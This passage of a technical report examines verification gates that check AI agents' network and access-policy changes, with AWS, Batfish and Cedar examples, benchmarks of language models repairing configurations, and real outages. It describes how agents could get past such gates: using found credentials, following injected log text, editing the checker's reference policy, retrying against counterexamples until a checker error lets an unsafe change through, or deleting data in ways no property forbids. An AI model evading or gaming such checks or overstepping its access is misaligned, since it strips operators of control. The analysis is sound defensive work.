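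The guarantee depends on which policy the customer chooses to compare each new version with. If it is the previous version, access can only shrink, and an agent that removes a permission by mistake can't restore it. If it is a fixed reference policy, access can grow and shrink as long as it stays within what the reference allows.

AWS's sample pipeline checks a policy against a fixed reference that allows everything except the use of iam:PassRole on a group of sensitive roles. iam:PassRole lets a principal hand a role to a service such as a virtual machine, so a developer who can create roles might use it to gain an administrator's access. A second check compares the policy with a list of sensitive actions, which here contains only the deletion of database tables. The first version of the sample's policy passes both checks. An edited version fails both because it adds permission to pass an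 administrator's role and to use every database action that begins with "Delete". AWS (2024) later added a check for public access.

These checks all set upper bounds on access, so a policy that allows nothing would pass them. A customer could set a lower bound by swapping the two policies in CheckNoNewAccess, which would then test whether the proposed policy is missing any required access.

The checks also don't block anything by themselves. In AWS's web console, running one is an optional step before saving a policy, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. In the sample pipeline, when someone submits an edit for review, a failed check only posts a comment. A customer who wants to block edits that fail has to automate the rejection.

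### The guarantee as an induction

Let s0 be the snapshot when the gate starts work, and let I(s) mean that snapshot s satisfies all the invariants. After each proposal, the next snapshot is either the old one, because the gate refused the change, or the proposed one, which has passed the check. So if

I(s0) and, for every n, I(sn) ⇒ I(sn+1)

then I(sn) holds for every n.

This proof by induction uses no facts about the agent, so it holds whether the agent is competent, confused, following instructions that an attacker hid in a log file, or deliberately trying to expose the database. It doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's decisions, which AWS warned "can't be predicted or guaranteed in advance" when it introduced its own policy controls for agents.

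A gate that checks the whole resulting snapshot also stops a forbidden change that is split into small steps, because it rejects whichever step completes the forbidden combination. He and Yu warn that steps a reviewer approves one at a time, such as opening a firewall, widening a role and exporting logs, can do serious harm together. A gate that checked each edit alone would miss this. Even the whole-snapshot check catches only harm that shows up in the configuration, and exported logs don't show up there.

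The first snapshot also has to satisfy the invariants. Batfish's developers always find errors in old networks, so the company may start with a violation. The gate would then reject every change that doesn't remove the violation, including unrelated changes, until someone fixes the fault or drops the invariant. Checking only that each change adds no new access avoids this problem, but it guarantees only that access never goes beyond what the first version allowed.

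### Why predicting the agent is harder

The company could instead try to work out in advance what an agent with permission to edit permissions could ever reach. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can do this for every system of permissions.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed list of commands can change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets Sam create a file and become its owner, and another lets the owner give Joe the right to read it.

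A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't have it. The table is safe for the right if no sequence of commands, however long, can lead to a leak.

The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
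- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another such right, which belongs to the subject where the machine is reading.
- Each move is a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command also creates a subject.

The machine reaches its final state exactly when the right that represents this state leaks. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can determine for every system of permissions whether a right will leak.

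The question is easier to answer for some systems. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes a single change to the table, but concede that such systems are not very realistic. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like Zelkova's. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, but neither is in the Turing machine proof.

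The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the question is unanswerable for AWS's permissions. But an agent that can create roles and attach policies has commands much like those in the model, so a general method for predicting what the agent could reach may be too slow or may not exist.

The gate avoids this problem because it evaluates only the next change. Harrison and colleagues note that it is easy to check whether a given command leaks a right from a given table. The gate checks each change in a similar way and refuses any that would break an invariant, so it doesn't have to compute where a long sequence of changes might lead.

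This guarantee fails if anything can change permissions without going through the gate. Suppose the agent proposes a policy that lets a backup program attach new policies to itself. In the resulting snapshot, no outsider can read the bucket, so the change passes. The backup program can then give itself, or anyone else, more access without another check. The company therefore needs an invariant that only the gate's broker can change permissions. AWS's rule about iam:PassRole blocks part of this route.

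### What the induction depends on

The inductive proof that He and Yu sketch for their design assumes that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker. This assumption fails if the agent finds an engineer's saved password. *KedgeFlow* (2026) adds that an agent may base its plan on tickets and logs that contain untrusted text, so someone who can write to a log could use any credentials the agent has. The assumption also fails if an engineer changes a router by hand during an outage, and the gate then has to read the live configuration and check all the invariants again before it accepts another change.

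The agent must also be unable to edit the checker or the properties it checks. In AWS's sample pipeline, the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions are files in a storage bucket. An agent with write access to that bucket could replace the reference policy with one that allows everything, and CheckNoNewAccess would then pass every later edit.

If agents help write the properties, a person has to check that the properties still forbid something. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes two automatic tests for this in software. One confirms that at least one input meets the specification's conditions, since a specification that never applies is trivially satisfied. The other inserts deliberate bugs and confirms that the proof fails for each one. The company could adapt the second test by proposing a rule that opens the database to the internet and checking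 that the gate rejects it.

If a solver runs out of time, it returns no verdict, so the gate has to block the change. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documentation, PASS means that the new policy allows no new access, while FAIL means only that it might. The service can also return an error, for instance when it is overloaded or can't process the policy. A script that blocks changes only on FAIL would let a change through whenever the check returned no verdict.

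Refusing a change is usually safe for both upper and lower bounds, because the old snapshot stays in place and has already passed both kinds of check. Refusal may not be safe if the environment has changed since those checks. For example, if a link has just failed and the web server can no longer reach the database, refusing the repair prolongs the outage.

Finally, the verifier's model has to match the real system. Bilal and colleagues list what can still make an approved change unsafe: system state that the model leaves out, out-of-date information, bugs in the verifier, and faults in the equipment or software that carries out the change. Such faults can leave the network in a state that the verifier never checked, even if it was right to approve the change.

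### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Suppose the company adds a payroll database and an internal web server where staff can see their payslips. At first, the internet can't reach the web server, and the web server can't reach the database. The invariant is that no chain of connections leads from the internet to the database.

One agent has the task of letting staff read their payslips at home, so it proposes opening the web server to the internet. Another agent is fixing an empty payslip page and proposes letting the web server query the database. The gate checks both proposals against the current snapshot:

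| Snapshot | Internet to web server | Web server to payroll database | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | closed | closed | holds |
| With the first change | open | closed | holds |
| With the second change | closed | open | holds |
| With both changes | open | open | fails |

The gate approves both, and the company ends up with the snapshot in the last row, which nobody checked. An attacker can now take over the web server and use it to read the payroll data. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) calls this kind of fault "write skew". In its example, two agents each follow the rules but spend at the same time, and together they exceed the system's $100,000 budget.

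The gate can prevent this by checking changes one at a time, as with the two rules that protected the database at the gateway. But each change then has to wait for the one before it, so a verifier that takes minutes per snapshot would delay a busy group of agents.

The gate can instead check proposals in parallel and check each one again just before applying it. He and Yu's broker does this by comparing the live state with the evidence behind the approval. In their example, it aborts if the security group the agent wants to edit has changed in the meantime. That would not be enough here if the two changes edit different security groups. The second check has to cover everything the invariant depends on, which for a chain of connections may be the whole network.

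Refusing a proposal whenever anything has changed would be safe but wasteful, since most changes don't affect each other. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) defines the conditions each operation needs. For example, an agent may restart a failed job only if the job's status is still "failed". The company could likewise recheck the invariants on the combined snapshot and refuse the change only if one fails.

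Giving each agent a fixed copy of the snapshot doesn't help. In the payroll example, the violation got through because both agents worked from the same fixed snapshot. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof that a fixed copy prevents a different fault, in which a tool changes after an agent plans to use it but before the agent does so.

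A gate that runs on several servers can have the same problem internally. KedgeFlow describes two tasks that present the same one-time permission at the same time. Both can succeed unless the servers share a record of used permissions.

Another way to allow parallel work is to attach a specification to each change, listing which effects of other changes are acceptable and which effects the change itself is guaranteed not to have. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches this approach, known as rely-guarantee reasoning. The specification for opening the web server would rule out a new connection from that server to the payroll database. The other change creates that connection, so the gate would detect the conflict.

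### A safe start and end with an unsafe moment between

A single change can also break an invariant while the broker is applying it. Suppose the gateway has a route to an old database and a deny rule that drops all internet packets sent to it. The company retires the database's address, and the agent proposes deleting both the route and the rule. The snapshots before and after the change are both safe, because the first has the deny rule and the second has no route. But if the broker deletes the rule first, the gateway can forward internet packets along the route until the broker deletes the route too.

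If the broker deletes the deny rule first, the database is exposed until the route is also deleted, which may take only a fraction of a second. But if the broker crashes between the two steps, or its connection times out before it receives confirmation of the second, the database may stay exposed for hours. Deleting the route first avoids the problem.

The gate could treat each step as a separate change and check the intermediate snapshots. If k steps run in a fixed order, there are k − 1 of these snapshots. If the steps run on different devices and can finish in any order, there are up to 2^k − 2, which is 1,022 for ten steps.

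In some cases, no order is safe. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with an entry switch and three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3. The network must block SSH traffic from guests and unknown machines, and allow everything else. At first, the entry switch sends traffic from these untrusted sources to F1, which blocks SSH. It sends students' traffic to F2 and staff traffic to F3, and both let everything through.

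The operators now want F2 to take over the guests, and F3 to handle students as well as staff. If they update the entry switch first, guests' SSH traffic passes through F2 unfiltered. If they update F2 first, it blocks students' SSH traffic. A safe order exists, but it has four steps:

1. Send the students' traffic to F3.
2. Wait until F2 has processed the packets already on their way.
3. Make F2 block SSH.
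4. Send the guests' traffic to F2.

If the operators instead wanted to swap the roles of F1 and F3, they could not do it safely just by installing the new configuration one part at a time.

The team's remedy is an update with per-packet consistency, which means the network handles each packet entirely under the old configuration or entirely under the new one. Changing every switch at the same instant would not achieve this, because a packet already in transit could pass through one switch under the old rules and the next under the new rules.

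The team uses a two-phase update. The switches at the network's edge stamp a version number on every packet. In the first phase, the switches inside the network receive the new rules, which apply only to packets with version 2. In the second phase, the edge switches start stamping packets with version 2. The old rules stay in place until the last packet with version 1 has left the network. In the example, a guest's packet goes to F1 if it has version 1 and to F2 if it has version 2, and both switches block SSH packets from guests.

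Reitblatt and colleagues proved that any property of individual packets' paths that holds in both the old and new configurations also holds throughout an update with per-packet consistency. They checked the proof with Coq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. A gate that uses this method therefore needs to check only the snapshots before and after a change. Reitblatt and colleagues also proved the converse, that only updates with per-packet consistency preserve every such property.

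The theorem covers properties such as access control and the absence of loops. It doesn't cover properties that involve timing or several packets together, so a link could become overloaded during the update even if its load is acceptable before and after. Switches may also need room for two sets of rules. Sukapuram and Barua (2015), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, write that the original method doesn't specify how to detect when the last packet using the old rules has left the network, or how to recover from a failed update.

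Access policies don't have version stamps like these. If an allow statement and the deny statement that limits it are in the same policy, the broker can replace the whole document at once. If they are in different policies, it has to remove the allow statement first.

### Repeated attempts against the same checker

All checkers have errors, and an agent that keeps trying is more likely to run into them. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 unsafe changes. If an agent submits different unsafe changes, and each has this chance independently, the probability that at least one of n gets through is

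1 − 0.999^n

which is about 1% for 10 attempts, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

The changes that the gate accepts can also be much less safe than the error rate suggests. Imagine that a team of careful engineers and an agent that tries many variations each submit 100,000 changes. The checker accepts all the safe ones and one in 1,000 of the unsafe ones:

| | Safe proposals | Unsafe proposals | Unsafe changes accepted | Unsafe share of accepted changes |
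|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Agent | 1,000 | 99,000 | 99 | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a checker's record with human engineers may not carry over to agents. Bilal and colleagues suggest limiting the probability that a change violates a property, and note that operators would have to estimate that probability for a stated set of incidents. An estimate from ordinary incidents would be too low for changes that an agent found by trying one variation after another.

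This can happen even if the agent has no bad intentions. Suppose someone asks it to let a supplier query the database from the supplier's office, and an invariant forbids this. Any change that grants the access will fail the check unless it exploits an error in the checker or a gap in the invariant, so an agent that retries until it succeeds will end up exploiting one.

Counterexamples can speed up this search because they show which packet caused the refusal, so the agent can vary the change until the verifier no longer finds such a packet. In the zone 51 example, Batfish wrongly reported the zone as isolated because of a leftover command that a real router would have ignored. If an agent added a similar command while looking for a configuration that passes, it would change the verdict without changing what the router does.

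A fixed checker gives the same answer every time, including when that answer is wrong. *VReAct* (2026) observes that this kind of gate provides repeatability rather than correctness, and that it passes any error its test doesn't express. Once an agent has found a change that exploits an error in the checker, the same method may work on every network that uses that checker.

Operators can limit the number of attempts an agent gets. Bilal and colleagues propose sending a refused change to a person with the evidence the agent has collected, but none of the studies they reviewed tested this procedure. Sending every refused change to a person also stops the agent from correcting honest mistakes by itself, so an operator might allow a few retries first.

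A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each accept one in 1,000 unsafe changes and their errors are independent, only one in a million gets past both. Batfish's two engines would not make independent errors, because both rely on the same forwarding tables. Running an accepted change on emulated routers with the vendors' own software would be a more independent test.

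## What has happened when language models write configurations and a verifier checks them?

Most experiments have used a verifier to give a language model feedback on its drafts, and few have tested one as a gate that decides which changes to accept. Good results in one use don't carry over to the other. Feedback is useful if it improves the drafts, even when the verifier misses some errors, but a gate's value depends on the quality of the changes it accepts. Companies have also begun to sell filters that check an agent's individual tool calls.

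| Use | What the checker examines | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | a draft configuration or policy | the model revises the draft |
| Gate | the snapshot that a change would produce | the configuration stays as it was |
| Filter | one tool call | the tool doesn't run |

### GPT-4 and two small tasks

*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023) paired GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, with network verifiers. In the first task, GPT-4 translated a router's configuration from Cisco's language into Juniper's. Batfish found the syntax errors, and Campion, a tool that compares two router configurations, found differences in behaviour. A script turned each finding into a plain-English prompt, for example that the original accepts a route that the translation rejects. After about 20 automatic prompts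 and 2 from a person, the tools found no more errors.

GPT-4 corrected wrong link costs and missing policies by itself. But its translation passed some routes into BGP that the original did not. GPT-4 usually changed nothing when given an automatic prompt about this error, and a person had to tell it which condition to add. It also sometimes brought back errors it had already fixed.

The second task was to configure a network of seven routers that connects a customer to several internet providers. Each provider had to be able to reach the customer, but not the other providers. When the team gave GPT-4 this goal for the whole network and returned a counterexample packet, it switched back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better with a separate rule for each router. The central router's rule was to tag every route with the provider it came from and, before announcing routes to a provider,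 drop those with other providers' tags.

GPT-4 put all the tags into a single filter rule, which a router reads as

tag 2 ∧ tag 3 ∧ tag 4 ∧ tag 5

when the task needed ∨. A route normally carries only one of these tags, so the filter would drop almost nothing. Batfish produced a route that got through, but GPT-4 couldn't work out the repair from it until a person told it to write a rule for each tag. This task took 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones.

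Both tasks were short, and the team pasted the "automatic" prompts into ChatGPT by hand because it had no API access. The results show that a verifier's findings can replace much of the manual checking, but that a correct counterexample doesn't always lead to a correct repair.

### Repairing broken networks

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on much larger problems. Its benchmark, Cornetto, contains 231 broken networks, each with 20 to 754 routers. A program generates a working configuration for each network, then adds one to eight faults, such as a wrong subnet mask or a missing route filter. The configurations average 16,000 lines, and the faults typically change less than 1% of the lines.

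Batfish simulates the working network, and the algorithms from Config2Spec turn its behaviour into a list of properties. The model receives the layout, the broken files and the properties that no longer hold, and has one attempt at a repair. Its fix score is

restored ÷ (restored + still violated + newly violated)

Suppose the faults violate 100 properties, and the repair restores 60 of them but breaks 20 others. The fix score is 60/120, or 50%, and the regression rate, which counts the new violations, is 20/120, or about 17%. A full repair would restore all 100 properties without breaking any others.

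| Model | Average fix score | Average regression rate | Full repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.2 had the best fix score of the nine models, but Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks and did less new damage. When a network had several faults, the models often found one or two and stopped. They also did worse on larger networks.

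A gate that required every property to hold would have accepted only about a quarter of GPT-5.2's repairs. It would also have rejected partial repairs that improved the network. A gate for emergency repairs might therefore require only that a change adds no new violations.

Cornetto can't show how often such a gate would accept a bad change, because the same Batfish analysis defines the correct behaviour and grades the repair. If Batfish gets a router's behaviour wrong, the grade is wrong too. The networks are also synthetic, and the test covers one environment for each. All nine language models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

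### What the verifier adds

The same group at ETH Zurich then tested models as agents on the Cornetto networks in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). An agent can look up files, edit them, undo its edits and submit a repair, with a limit of 30 steps. The team reports average gains of 12% in repairing faults and 17% in avoiding new ones. The agents in that comparison had no verifier while they worked, so the gains must come from the other tools.

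The team tested the verifier's own contribution on two models. For GPT-5 mini, the results were:

| Setup | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent without a verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with a verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with a verifier, all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

With the verifier, GPT-5 mini introduced about 70% fewer new violations but also repaired less. The team suspects that the extra checks made it more cautious. Each check also uses one of the 30 steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, the verifier cut new violations from 5.6% to 2.9% and raised the fix score from 18.6% to 20.0%.

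The agents could run the same check that later graded them, and on average they ran it two or three times per task. Even so, GPT-5 mini's average fix score stayed below 50%. The verifier's output identified which properties failed, but the model still had to find the faulty lines among thousands. The agents could also submit repairs that failed the check, so these results only show the effect of using the verifier for feedback. They suggest that the clearest benefit of this feedback is less collateral damage. Asadli and colleagues suggest screening edits against known invariants as future work.

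### Behaviour and text can disagree

Some benchmarks compare a model's configuration with a reference answer line by line, although different configurations can have the same effect. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured both the text of the configuration and the behaviour of the network. Agents configured emulated networks that ran the router vendors' software. After an agent submitted its work, hidden tests ran diagnostic commands and compared the output with what the task required. The team ran 480 tasks with four models, each with and without extended reasoning.

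DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 65.6% of the tasks without extended reasoning and 79.4% with it. Extended reasoning lowered its text score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.759 to 0.739, so a benchmark based on text would have ranked the worse setting first. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had a text score of 0.508 in a setting where it passed only 4.6% of the tasks.

The best result on NetConfArena was 85.2%, from DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning. This can't be fairly compared with the 25.5% on Cornetto. NetConfArena's tasks come from manuals, tutorials and practice labs, and the agents could test their work as they went. The standard for passing is also lower, because each task has a short list of tests, while Cornetto checks thousands of properties on average.

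Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes or cut off another part of the network. They test for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it. They don't measure how many passing configurations had such side effects.

### A policy language built for analysis

Access policies allow a stricter test, because a solver can compare a generated policy with a correct one on every possible request. Much of this work uses Cedar, the newer AWS policy language. Its developers prove properties of a formal model and test the real engine against that model.

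Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoCedar* why Cedar is easy to analyse. Its permit and forbid rules combine the same way as the allow and deny statements in AWS's older language. A schema declares the types of user, resource and action and their attributes, and a validator rejects any policy that refers to anything the schema doesn't declare. Cedar's symbolic compiler then translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which can compare two policies, as Zelkova does, and return a counterexample.

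The proofs about Cedar don't show that a particular policy is the one its author wanted. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments during business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the manager is working from the company's own network. The correct condition is

business hours ∧ (approved ∨ corporate network)

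A model might write the exception as a separate permit rule, which gives

(business hours ∧ approved) ∨ corporate network

This is valid Cedar, but a manager on the corporate network can now issue payments at three in the morning.

Mistakes like this are common even in the newest models. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 one attempt at each of 375 policies, without feedback. At least 97% of each model's policies were valid, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's met all the upper and lower bounds for their task. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes another typical error, in which a model grants access to "project-\*" when the requirement covers only "project-data/\*".

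### Feedback on access policies

AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, sets the bounds on a policy before a language model writes it. It breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another language model approves each one. AutoCedar then combines the approved statements into a plan of upper and lower bounds, which the model writing the policy can't change. The symbolic compiler checks the model's draft against this plan. If the draft fails, AutoCedar tells the model whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually provides a counterexample.

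The team tested the feedback on 100 tasks that came with a schema and a plan, using GPT-5.5:

| What the model received | Policies that met the whole plan |
|---|---|
| Schema and description, one attempt | 85 |
| Schema and plan, one attempt | 84 |
| The verifier's ordinary error messages, repeated attempts | 94 |
| AutoCedar's full feedback, repeated attempts | 100 |

This is stronger evidence that feedback helps than the network experiments provide, because the tasks and the model stayed the same. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts, but with the same limit of 20 attempts, the model solved six more tasks when the feedback was clearer. With the clearer feedback, it took 2.2 attempts on average.

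A verifier can also provide feedback during training. Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct policies, which raised its success rate from 2.7% to 42.9%. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that earn a reward. Rewarding it only for policies that met the whole plan added just half a percentage point. The model failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, so it learned nothing from them.

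Their best method gives the model a hint in such cases. The hint describes each check that most attempts failed, with a counterexample if there is one. The model tries again, and the training adjusts it to produce the successful policies without the hint. This raised the success rate to 46.9%, a gain of 15 policies out of 375. On a larger model the gain was only 6 policies. The team ran the training only once for each model.

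The trained 9B model beat both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but the test scenarios came from the same 44 templates as its training data, and the two larger models weren't trained on those templates. The plans also came from AutoCedar. If a plan misstates a requirement, training rewards the model for repeating the error.

### Policies that passed and were still wrong

Vatsa and colleagues measured how often that happens. They wrote 200 access specifications and used a program to compile each into a correct policy. A language model then rewrote the specifications as ordinary requirements. AutoCedar received the requirements and the schema, but not the correct policy, and had to generate its own plan.

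It finished 197 policies, and all of them passed every check in their plans. The symbolic compiler then compared them with the correct policies. It found that 178 allowed exactly the right requests and 19 did not. So almost 10% of the policies that passed were wrong. In every case the error was in the plan:

- In 16 cases, the plan required access that the correct policy denies.
- In 2 cases, the plan ruled out access that the correct policy allows.
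- In 1 case, it did both.

Most of the errors therefore gave someone too much access. A gate that used these plans would have let all 19 policies through, even with a perfect solver.

In one of the team's examples, a musician lets members of her band download her album. If the schema gives each user only a role, such as "band member", the policy lets members of any band download it. No later check can catch this mistake, because the schema cannot express which band someone belongs to. In the team's run, the model avoided the mistake by recording the members of each band.

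AutoCedar still did much better than the same model writing policies directly, which got 132 of the 200 right. But the 10% error rate may not hold elsewhere. Real documents are usually less explicit than the requirements used here, which would raise it. Human reviewers might lower it by catching some of the faulty plans, but the team has not yet evaluated the system with them.

### What large companies run

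Some large companies already use language models to manage their networks. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a system at Meta in which several agents share the work. To help the agents plan, Confucius represents each workflow as a directed acyclic graph, a chart of steps that never loops back. This puts the steps in order but doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting snapshot. Protogeros and colleagues cite Confucius and systems at ByteDance and Alibaba as examples of industry practice that keeps a person involved.

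*MeshAgent*, a research system described on Microsoft's website, extracts invariants from sample queries and uses them both to guide the model and to validate its output. This saves people from writing the invariants, but the check could omit a requirement that no sample query reflects.

### A filter on tool calls

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a commercial product that uses Cedar to control agents. AWS released a preview in December 2025 and made it generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In June 2026 AWS added support for Guardrails, its content filters, according to the cloud consultancy Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026).

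The agent sends its tool calls through a gateway, a program between it and the tools (not the router in the example company). The gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it. For each call, the policy engine checks the caller, the tool and the input, then allows or denies the call. This decision concerns a single request, so it doesn't need a solver.

A sample policy in Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* permits a refund if

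role = refund-agent ∧ amount < 200

If this is the only policy, a solver can prove before deployment that no single refund of 200 or more will be allowed, whatever the agent does. But the rule doesn't include a running total, so the agent could still issue ten refunds of 199 each.

The policies are separate from the agent's code, so security, compliance and operations teams can write them without the agent's developers. They can write a policy in Cedar or describe it in English, which the service converts to Cedar. The policy must fit a schema that AWS generates from the list of tools behind the gateway, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. A policy therefore can't refer to a tool or an input that doesn't exist.

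Vatsa and colleagues point out that AgentCore checks converted policies only for general faults, such as conflicting rules, and not against a reviewed statement of each requirement. The faulty payment policy would pass a check for validity. The low scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are a good reason for a team to test a converted policy on requests it should deny, although they don't measure AWS's converter.

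AWS argues that the language model can't circumvent a checkpoint outside the agent. This is a vendor's claim about the design, not a measured result, and it applies only to calls that go through the gateway. An agent that can also run commands on a server might reach the same tools without going through it.

A filter also can't replace a gate on configuration changes. In the payroll example, the call that opens the internal web server to the internet is harmless until another agent connects that server to the payroll database. A rule based only on the caller and the input gives the same result whether or not that connection exists, whereas a gate would check the whole snapshot.

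The company could combine the filter and the gate by allowing the agent only one infrastructure tool, which submits proposals to the gate. The filter would then enforce one of the gate's main conditions, that the agent can't apply changes itself, as long as the agent has no other route to the infrastructure.

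## Which kinds of damage would the checks stop, and which would pass?

A verification gate stops a change only if the change breaks a property, and an agent can do great damage without breaking any. The extreme case is an agent that deletes everything. If the example company's gateway forwards nothing and its bucket's policy allows no requests, no internet traffic reaches the database and no outsider can read a file, so every upper-bound property holds even though the company's website is down.

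### Why removing access never breaks an upper bound

Let A(s) be the set of everything that snapshot s allows, including both the packets that can get from one place to another and the requests that an access policy grants. An upper-bound property specifies a forbidden set F and requires

A(s) ∩ F = ∅

Suppose s satisfies this property, and an agent proposes a snapshot t that allows nothing new:

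A(t) ⊆ A(s)

Since t allows only things that s allows, and s allows nothing that F forbids, t satisfies the property too, whatever F contains. Mathematicians call this monotonicity.

A lower-bound property specifies a required set Q and requires Q ⊆ A(s). Here monotonicity works the other way. Adding access never breaks a lower bound, so a network that delivers every packet satisfies all lower bounds on reachability. A gate with both kinds of property keeps the snapshot between two limits:

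Q ⊆ A(s) ⊆ the complement of F

The agent can still choose any snapshot between them, including one that breaks a requirement nobody wrote down.

The argument is about access, and removing configuration can add access. Deleting a deny rule does, and losing a link can too. Config2Spec gives an example in which a link failure sent traffic around an ACL. A gate therefore has to check deletions as well against the upper bounds on access.

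Lower bounds need careful wording. Suppose the company requires that the web server can reach every database. If an agent deletes the only database, the property still holds, because there is no database left that the server can't reach. To catch the deletion, the company has to name the database in the property or separately require that it exists.

### Damage that breaks neither kind of bound

Suppose the company's gate checks two upper bounds: no internet traffic reaches the database, and no outside identity can read the bucket. It also checks three lower bounds: the internet can reach the web server, and the web server can reach the database and read the bucket. An agent could then do the following:

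| What the agent does | Upper bounds | Lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lets anyone read the bucket | one fails | hold |
| Disconnects the database from the gateway | hold | one fails |
| Deletes every row in the database | hold | hold |
| Replaces the files in the bucket with out-of-date copies | hold | hold |
| Starts a backup that overloads the web server's connection | hold | hold |
| Installs web server software that crashes | hold | hold |

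The gate blocks only the first two. The other four leave every path and permission as it was.

The company can't block the packets that delete rows without also blocking those that read them, because the web server sends both to port 5432. The two kinds of packet differ only in their contents, which network verifiers normally don't model.

Access policies can do better because each request specifies an action. The bucket's policy lets the web server read files but not delete them, and an upper-bound property can prevent a later change from letting it delete them. But an agent that removes old files needs permission to delete. A policy can confine it to one folder but can't determine which files there somebody still needs.

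The out-of-date files pass because every request is legitimate and only the content is wrong. The overloaded connection passes because reachability checks test only whether a packet can take a path, not how many packets take it at once. Alibaba built Jingubang to check traffic load for this reason.

The crash passes the checks because a network verifier counts a packet as delivered once it reaches the right machine. The machine keeps its address after its software crashes, so packets still arrive, but visitors get no reply.

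### Two backbone failures

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's data centres lost contact with each other. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the data centres, and unintentionally took down all its connections. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Facebook's parent company, Meta. Draining a router means moving traffic away from it so that engineers can work on it. This is routine for one router, but a network can't work if every router is drained at once.

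A second failure followed. Facebook's DNS servers were still running but could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew the BGP announcements that let the rest of the internet find them, according to Communications of the ACM.

The first failure resembles the agent that deletes everything, because losing the backbone broke no upper bound on traffic between data centres. It would have violated a lower bound requiring that every data centre can reach the others. A gate checking that lower bound could have stopped the command, provided it first computed the command's effect on the routers.

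Facebook's systems already audited such commands, but a bug in the audit tool kept it from stopping this one. The exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain, according to Communications of the ACM. It is therefore unclear whether the tool computed the network that would result or compared the command with a list of rules. Metha's tests of Batfish show that formal verifiers have bugs too.

Predicting the DNS failure would have needed a different check. The servers withdrew their routes because the backbone had failed, so an analysis that assumed all links were working would not have predicted the withdrawal. Minesweeper can search combinations of failures, but only up to a number the operator sets, and here the whole backbone failed.

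On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, deleted a filter from its distribution routers while tidying up their configuration, according to Xona Partners' independent review, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The filter had limited which BGP routes these routers passed into OSPF, the protocol Rogers used inside its network. Deleting it added routes to OSPF, because the routers then passed on their full BGP tables.

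The flood of routes exhausted the core routers' processing capacity and memory, and the routers began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. Rogers took about 26 hours to restore everything.

A reachability check would probably have passed this change. The extra routes led to places that the network could already reach, and Batfish's model predicts which routes a router chooses, not whether the router has enough memory to hold them. A property about the routes themselves would have been more useful:

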